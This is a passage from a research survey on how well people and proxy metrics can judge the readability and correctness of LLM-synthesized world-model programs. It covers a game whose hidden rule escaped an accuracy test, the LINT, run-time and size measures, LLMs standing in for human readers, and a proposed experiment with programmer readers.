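The game was a small chess-like game on a 5 × 5 board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that the player with more pieces wins if both generals are still alive after 100 moves. GPT-5.4-mini received the rules without this addition, along with recordings of about 40 games between players who moved at random, and wrote a program for the game. A program passed if it predicted every recorded transition correctly. A planner then used the program to play against the same planner using the true rules.

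Nine of 20 programs passed with 100% accuracy. Counting a draw as half a win, these nine scored 34.5% in play, while the planner with the true rules scored 49.9% against itself, a difference of 15.4 percentage points (95% interval 13.5 to 17.3). When GPT-5.4-mini received the complete rules, all 20 programs passed and scored 47.1%, so most of the difference came from the missing rule.

The accuracy test missed the fault because random players and competent players reach different positions. The extra rule decided about 2.5% of random games, most of which ended early, but about half of the games between competent players. If a rule decides a share r of random games, the chance that N games never show it is

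(1 − r)ᴺ

With r = 0.0253 and N = 40, the chance that the recordings never show the rule is about 36%. Bringing it below 1% would take 180 games. To estimate the expected harm from relying on the test, Aguilar Martín multiplies this chance by the loss in play that the missing rule causes. The formula leaves out cases where the recordings contain evidence of a rule but the LLM doesn't learn it.

Those cases were common. In the ten runs where the extra rule did decide a recorded game, the program failed the accuracy test, but GPT-5.4-mini didn't work out the rule from its failures. In a separate test with up to 200 games, GPT-5.4-mini and a larger model in the same family each wrote 60 programs, and none contained the rule. Aguilar Martín also tried repair with 54 real transitions chosen because they showed the rule in action. After 12 rounds, both models' programs reached 95.9% accuracy on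 the test but still lacked the rule. When given the rule in words, GPT-5.4-mini coded it correctly the first time. These results suggest that telling an LLM the missing rule works better than showing it more counterexamples, though each repair condition had only one run per model and other LLM families might do better.

In other experiments, too, more accurate predictions sometimes led to worse play, though the results were usually at least as good. *Mind-Studio* reports 56 comparisons between two sources of predictions for the same game and planner. The more accurate source led to a better result in 16 comparisons, an equal result in 28, and a worse one in 12. In the text environments that Bai and colleagues used, a neural model called Word2World had the highest average Token F1, at 0.85, but an agent that used it completed only 63.5% of its tasks, compared with 74.4% for an agent with no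 world model.

Aguilar Martín decided whether a program had learned the rule in the chess-like game by looking for it in the code, which he could do because he had invented the rule. Another reader who knew the full rules could find the fault by checking what happens after 100 moves and seeing that the code that ends the game never compares the number of pieces. A reader who knew only the incomplete rules would see no fault, because the program matched those rules exactly. As with the missing outer walls in the grid program, reading the code shows what the model predicts, but the reader needs some other source of knowledge to see that the prediction is wrong.

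In a very small environment, testing can establish whether a program is correct without anyone reading it. Aguilar Martín checked a synthesized program for tic-tac-toe against the true game in all 5,478 positions that players can reach, and found no difference that could affect a planner. This method needs a correct version of the game to compare with, and it quickly takes much more computation as games get larger. One of the other games, Trike, has more than 3 million reachable positions.

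Anyone who reads carefully can find other faults without a rulebook. BabyAI is a grid environment in which the agent reads how many steps away each object is, and the printed program stores these distances. When the agent moves forward, the program leaves the distances unchanged, with a comment that movement doesn't affect the positions of objects. That is true of positions in the room but not of distances from the agent. A box three steps ahead should be two steps ahead after the move, but the program still predicts three. PatchWorld-Simple nevertheless had the highest Token F1 of any program-based method on BabyAI, 0.85, because a reply with one wrong number still shares most of its words with the correct one.

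## Testing whether a reader has understood the model

No published experiment seems to have tested how well people understand a synthesized world model after reading it. A few experiments come close, and several teams have proposed proxy measures, which score a program without human readers.

### Experiments that come close

Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns rules in a logic language from examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes an experiment by Muggleton and colleagues (2018) in which people couldn't reliably work out a concept from the training examples alone. But they could apply the definition that an ILP system had learned to new cases.

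The experiment used a standard that Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A weak machine learner uses data to improve its predictions. A strong one also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong one also teaches this to people, who then do better than they would by studying the data themselves. Program world models meet the strong standard, but nobody seems to have tested whether any meets the ultra-strong one.

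Muggleton and colleagues also defined comprehensibility as something an experimenter can measure. As *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) reports it, a program's comprehensibility for a group of people is their average accuracy when they apply it to new material, after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, measure the benefit of an explanation as

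E = τₑₓ − τₕ

where τₑₓ is the average score of people who studied the machine's explanation and τₕ is the average score of similar people who studied only examples. If people score 72% with the explanation and 60% without it, the benefit is 12 points.

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) tested people on two simple games and found that explanations could help or harm them. According to Ai and colleagues, an explanation does harm when it takes more effort to absorb than the problem takes to solve unaided. A long program for a simple environment could therefore leave its readers worse off than a few examples would.

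Other experiments tested how well people predict an environment or an agent, but didn't give them a program to read. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), 25 people watched 20 steps of someone's behavior and predicted the next five actions. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let 517 people explore small grid worlds freely and then gave them one of three kinds of task: filling in hidden parts of a scene, reporting when the world's rules had changed, or planning a route to a target. People did much better than five leading AI models. These tasks would also suit people who had learned about a world by reading its code.

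### Rebuilding a program from its explanation

Without human readers, researchers usually fall back on line counts and complexity metrics, which predict understanding poorly. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed a measure based on what a program does. They call it LINT, and it has four steps:

1. An LLM, the explainer, receives a program and a description of its programming language. It explains the program in plain English, without jargon and without going line by line.
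2. Another LLM checks the explanation for jargon. If it finds any, the explainer tries again.
3. A further LLM, the reconstructor, receives the explanation and the description of the language, but not the program. It writes five programs from them.
4. Software compares the behavior of each new program with the original and keeps the best score.

For a set Π of n programs, the formula is

LINT(Π, B) = (1/n) Σ B(π, Lᵣ(Lₑ(π, G, C), G))

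where the sum runs over the programs π in Π. Lₑ is the explainer, Lᵣ is the reconstructor, G is the description of the language, and C is the list of constraints on the explanation. B measures how similarly two programs behave, usually from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical).

Bashir and colleagues tested LINT on programs that they or others had deliberately made obscure. They began with ten standard problems in C, such as sorting and computing factorials. GPT-4 rebuilt all of the ordinary solutions (a score of 1) and none of the obscure ones (a score of 0). But the obscure programs had won a contest for unreadable code, so this test shows only that LINT can distinguish extreme cases. The ordinary programs were also easy to rebuild, because once an LLM has identified that a program computes factorials, it can write one without using any details of how the original worked.

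A harder test used policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game. The researchers added lines that didn't change a policy's behavior, putting 10 or 23 in computer-synthesized policies and 38 or 71 in human-written ones.

| Policies | What B compares | Original | Fewer useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 synthesized | Actions chosen | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| 20 synthesized | Results of matches | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
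| 10 human-written | Actions chosen | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 10 human-written | Results of matches | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Scores fell as the useless code increased. With 23 useless lines, GPT-4's reconstructions were no better than a different policy picked at random from the synthesized set, which chose the same action as the original 73.3% of the time. This result is relevant to world models because PatchWorld's programs also contain code that does nothing. But Bashir and colleagues assumed that useless lines make a program harder for people to understand, and didn't compare LINT with human readers.

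One printed example also makes it less clear what the score measures. The original policy trains Workers upward, Light units to the left and Heavy units toward the enemy. The explanation mentions none of these directions, but the reconstructed program gets all three right. They must have come from somewhere else, perhaps the description of the language or luck over five attempts.

The score also depends on which states B covers. Suppose the explainer described the grid program as "the agent moves one square at a time, walls block it, and it needs a key for the door". A reconstructor might reasonably add the outer walls that the original program lacks. An agent that starts at (0, 1) without the key can face 36 combinations of state and action in the real room, and 13 of them involve an outer wall. The two programs would agree on the other 23, for a score of 0.64. If B used only recorded moves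 that never touched an outer wall, the score would be 1, even though the explanation omitted the program's main error.

Bashir and colleagues warn that an LLM may have more information about a game than the people who are supposed to learn from the program, so a high LINT score doesn't mean those people would understand it. LINT may also score a clear program too low if the LLM can't interpret the programming language. They advise against training a system to maximize LINT, because the explainer might then pass on the code itself. They still regard user studies as the best evidence.

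### Run time and size

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) estimate the work of understanding a policy without using LLMs. They use the time a computer takes to run the policy once as a proxy for the work of following one decision, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the work of reading all of it. These correspond to the two meanings of simulatability that Lipton distinguished.

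Before measuring, they "unfold" each policy by translating it into plain Python that carries out every operation in sequence. Otherwise, a neural network could look simple because a specialized library does its calculations quickly. One unfolded policy, for driving a car up a hill, calculates three sums from the car's position p and velocity v:

- y₀ = 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- y₁ = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
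- y₂ = −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

The policy then chooses the action with the largest sum. If p is −0.5 and v is 0.02, the sums are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it chooses action 2.

Kohler and colleagues compared their measurements with earlier user studies instead of testing readers themselves. Those studies had found that people understand decision trees more easily than models built from equations, and that the size of a model matters. Consistent with this, trees ranked ahead of neural networks when measured by run time. They did not always rank ahead when measured by size, because a neural network could take fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues note that this fits Lipton's argument about compact networks. Without unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same score however large they were, which contradicts the user studies' finding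 that size matters.

This agreement is about which types of model are easier, and doesn't show that run time predicts how well people understand a particular program. A computer multiplies two decimals about as easily as it compares them, but a person needs much longer to multiply. Neither size nor run time accounts for how names help a reader. Replacing `has_key` with `v4` makes the grid program smaller and barely changes its speed, so by these measures the version without meaningful names is at least as readable.

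Unfolding would also remove much of what matters in a world model. Writing out every library function in full would erase any benefit readers get from already knowing the function. Kohler and colleagues add that if the state determines how many times a loop runs, the unfolded program changes size from step to step, as it would in world models that loop over the objects on a screen.

### Language models as substitute readers

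An LLM could also answer the questions in place of a human participant. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether LLMs use the explanations they receive when they do this. The LLM had to predict the output of a text classifier, such as one that decides whether a biography describes a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so an LLM that always gave the correct label would score 0.5.

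LLMs scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes. To score that high, they had to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors without having seen any of its predictions. Adding explanations usually raised the score only a little. Two explanation methods had the same average score, 0.712, although the main concept one displayed for dentists was a list of academic words that counted against the label, while the other's was a list of words like "teeth" that counted in favor of it.

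Replacing the class names with "Class_0" and "Class_1" caused a new problem, because the best explanation was then one that only revealed which class each label stood for and contained nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues don't claim that LLMs ignore explanations, and explanations helped more when the classification was difficult. They used text instead of code and tested models with at most 15 billion parameters and no reasoning step, so larger models might behave differently.

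Readers can take a similar shortcut with world models. An LLM with prior knowledge of Montezuma's Revenge would predict that the player falls off a platform, even if the program predicts otherwise. WorldCoder's model lets the player fly, so a question about that case would show whether the reader was using the program or prior knowledge. For this reason, Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases where the model is wrong. The advice applies equally to human readers who know the game.

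In *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) compared LLMs with the 63 people whom Scalabrino and colleagues had tested on Java methods. They counted a method as understood if people answered at least half of the questions about it correctly. In some tests, an LLM answered the same questions. In others, it summarized a method many times, and the researchers checked whether the summaries agreed with each other or with the judgment of a stronger LLM.

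The study found that LLMs match professional developers best and undergraduates worst. Its main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of a method's "understandable" verdicts that are right with the share of understandable cases it finds. Comparing GPT-4o's summaries with a reference summary gave an F1 score of 86.4% for professionals and 59.2% for undergraduates.

But that test labeled every piece of code understandable, so the difference in scores can only come from how much each group understood. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of cases that people understood. The professionals' score of 86.4% means that they understood about 76% of cases, and the undergraduates' score of 59.2% means that they understood about 42%.

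A better measure is AUC, the chance that a method people understood gets a higher score than one they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and most results for the whole group were close to that. The nine LLMs reached 0.59 to 0.71 for professionals when the researchers compared summaries with a reference, while the results for undergraduates and master's students stayed around 0.5. These are the best values over many cutoffs, and only 13 participants were professionals, so the evidence for a match with professionals is modest. Telling an LLM to act as a bachelor's student or a senior engineer did not reliably make it more like one.

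LLMs can also be poor judges of what helps people learn. Ai and colleagues used LLMs to turn ILP programs into plain-English lessons on finding faults in electrical circuits. LLM judges rated explanations produced this way above the hand-written templates from earlier studies. But in a trial with people, the LLM-generated lessons gave no advantage over studying alone. Short explanations by experts helped only the learners who had done better at the start. The researchers call these results exploratory. The mismatch may have arisen because they asked the judges to reward depth and detail, which a person learning a simple strategy may not need.

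### Models that only agents need to read

Zhang and colleagues define a "readable world model" as one that coding agents can read, whether or not people can. The agents in their main experiments ran GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting and read the environment's own source code, so they didn't have to deal with synthesized code or with differences between the program and the environment.

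A program can easily meet this definition without being readable in practice for people. At ten tokens a line, PoE-World's 4,000-line model is about 40,000 tokens long. A current LLM can take that in at once, but a person would need many hours to read it carefully. An agent can also correct a misreading by trying out its strategy and revising it, so a good final strategy doesn't show that the agent understood the code when it first read it.

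If only agents use a world model, their success may be all that matters. But a person who has to approve or correct the model needs to understand either the code or an agent's explanation of it, and the trial by Ai and colleagues shows that LLM judges can rate an explanation highly even when it doesn't help people. Zhang and colleagues compared agents that could see the source code with agents that couldn't, which separates the value of the code from what the agents could do without it. The same comparison would be just as useful in a test with people.

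### A test with human readers

A direct test could give groups of programmers different versions of one world model. The environment should be a grid game with about 15 rules, and it should be new because people who know a game can answer from memory. Aguilar Martín chose his chess-like game partly for this reason, after checking that the LLM couldn't recall how the pieces moved. A few rules should be surprising, such as a rule that a key works only once.

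| Version | Length | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Short | about 100 lines | States general rules |
| Long | about 400 lines | Handles many special cases separately and repeats code |
| Library with neutral names | about 200 lines | Moves the long version's repeated code into 12 functions, `f1` to `f12` |
| Library with correct names | about 200 lines | Gives those functions accurate names |
| Library with misleading names | about 200 lines | Gives them plausible but wrong names |

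All five versions should make the same prediction in every reachable state, and the game should be small enough for software to confirm this. The versions should also use the same variable names and have no comments. The researchers plant the same three errors in each version. Every participant gets a short description of the game and 40 recorded moves, but a control group gets no code.

The readers could be professional developers with at least two years of Python experience, assigned to the groups at random. Each person should see only one version, since reading any of them reveals the rules in the others. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ points between two groups, at the 5% significance level, requires about 16σ²/Δ² people per group, where σ is the standard deviation of their scores. If σ is 20 points and Δ is 15, this comes to about 29 people, so six groups of 30 would make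 180. Detecting smaller differences or drawing conclusions about students would require more people.

Readers first study their material for 30 minutes, then spend up to 70 minutes on five tasks:

| Task | Questions and time limit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next state | 8 states, 2 minutes each | The program's output |
| Answer a "what if" question | 6 changes to a rule or object, 2 minutes each | The output of the changed program |
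| State a general rule | 4 questions about what can ever happen, 3 minutes each | The result of a search through all reachable states |
| Find errors | 3 planted errors, 15 minutes in total | The faulty lines, with a penalty for marking correct ones |
| Make an edit | 1 new rule, 15 minutes | Correct predictions in hidden test states |

Readers can see the code throughout the test. Under Muggleton and colleagues' definition, they would have to answer without it, but with 400 lines that would mostly test memory, and someone who maintains a world model can always look at the code. Readers can't run the program, because they could then get the predictions without understanding the code. For the error task, they also receive a correct rulebook to check the code against. This task has to come after the earlier questions because the rulebook would give away some of their answers. *Explanatory machine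 learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) found that the order in which people meet concepts affects how well they understand them, so every group should follow the same order.

None of the eight states in the prediction task should appear in the 40 recorded moves. Four could be ordinary, two could depend on a rare rule, and two could be cases where the program is wrong about the game. The rare-rule states need to be chosen deliberately because random play may never show those rules, as in Aguilar Martín's game. The cases where the program is wrong help show whether people are reading it, because someone who follows the code will give the program's answer, while someone who guesses from the description will more often give the game's.

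After each answer, readers rate how likely they are to be right, from 0% to 100%. If a group's average confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 60%, the group is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Misleading names might increase this gap even if they hardly change accuracy.

Each comparison between groups answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Any version and no code | What reading the program adds to the description and examples |
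| Short and long | The cost of special cases and repeated code |
| Long and neutral library | The effect of moving repeated code into functions |
| Correct and neutral names | The benefit of good names |
| Misleading and neutral names | The harm from bad names |

The control group can do only the first three tasks, because the others require code. The neutral names provide the comparison that NomNom's study lacked. Comparing the short and long versions can't separate the effect of length from the effect of repetition. A 400-line program without repetition would need more rules, and then the two groups would be learning different games.

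The researchers should decide in advance what counts as readable in practice. They might require that at least 80% of developers predict seven of the eight states correctly within the time limit. If 27 of 30 developers (90%) did so, the 95% interval would run from about 74% to 97%. Because that range extends below 80%, the researchers would need to test more developers to be confident that the program had passed.

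Matching the versions' accuracy matters because a short program can be easy to predict only because it leaves rules out. Programs from real systems will rarely match, so a test that used them should report both how often readers correctly predict the program's output and how often they correctly predict the environment. Suppose a short program correctly predicts 70% of held-out states, and its readers correctly predict its output 95% of the time. A long program correctly predicts 98% of the states, and its readers correctly predict its output 80% of the time. If readers' mistakes are independent of the programs' errors and never happen to give the right answer, readers of the short program predict the environment correctly 66.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.70), and readers of the long program do so 78.4% of the time (0.80 × 0.98). People would therefore learn more about the environment from the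 long program, even though the short one is easier to understand.
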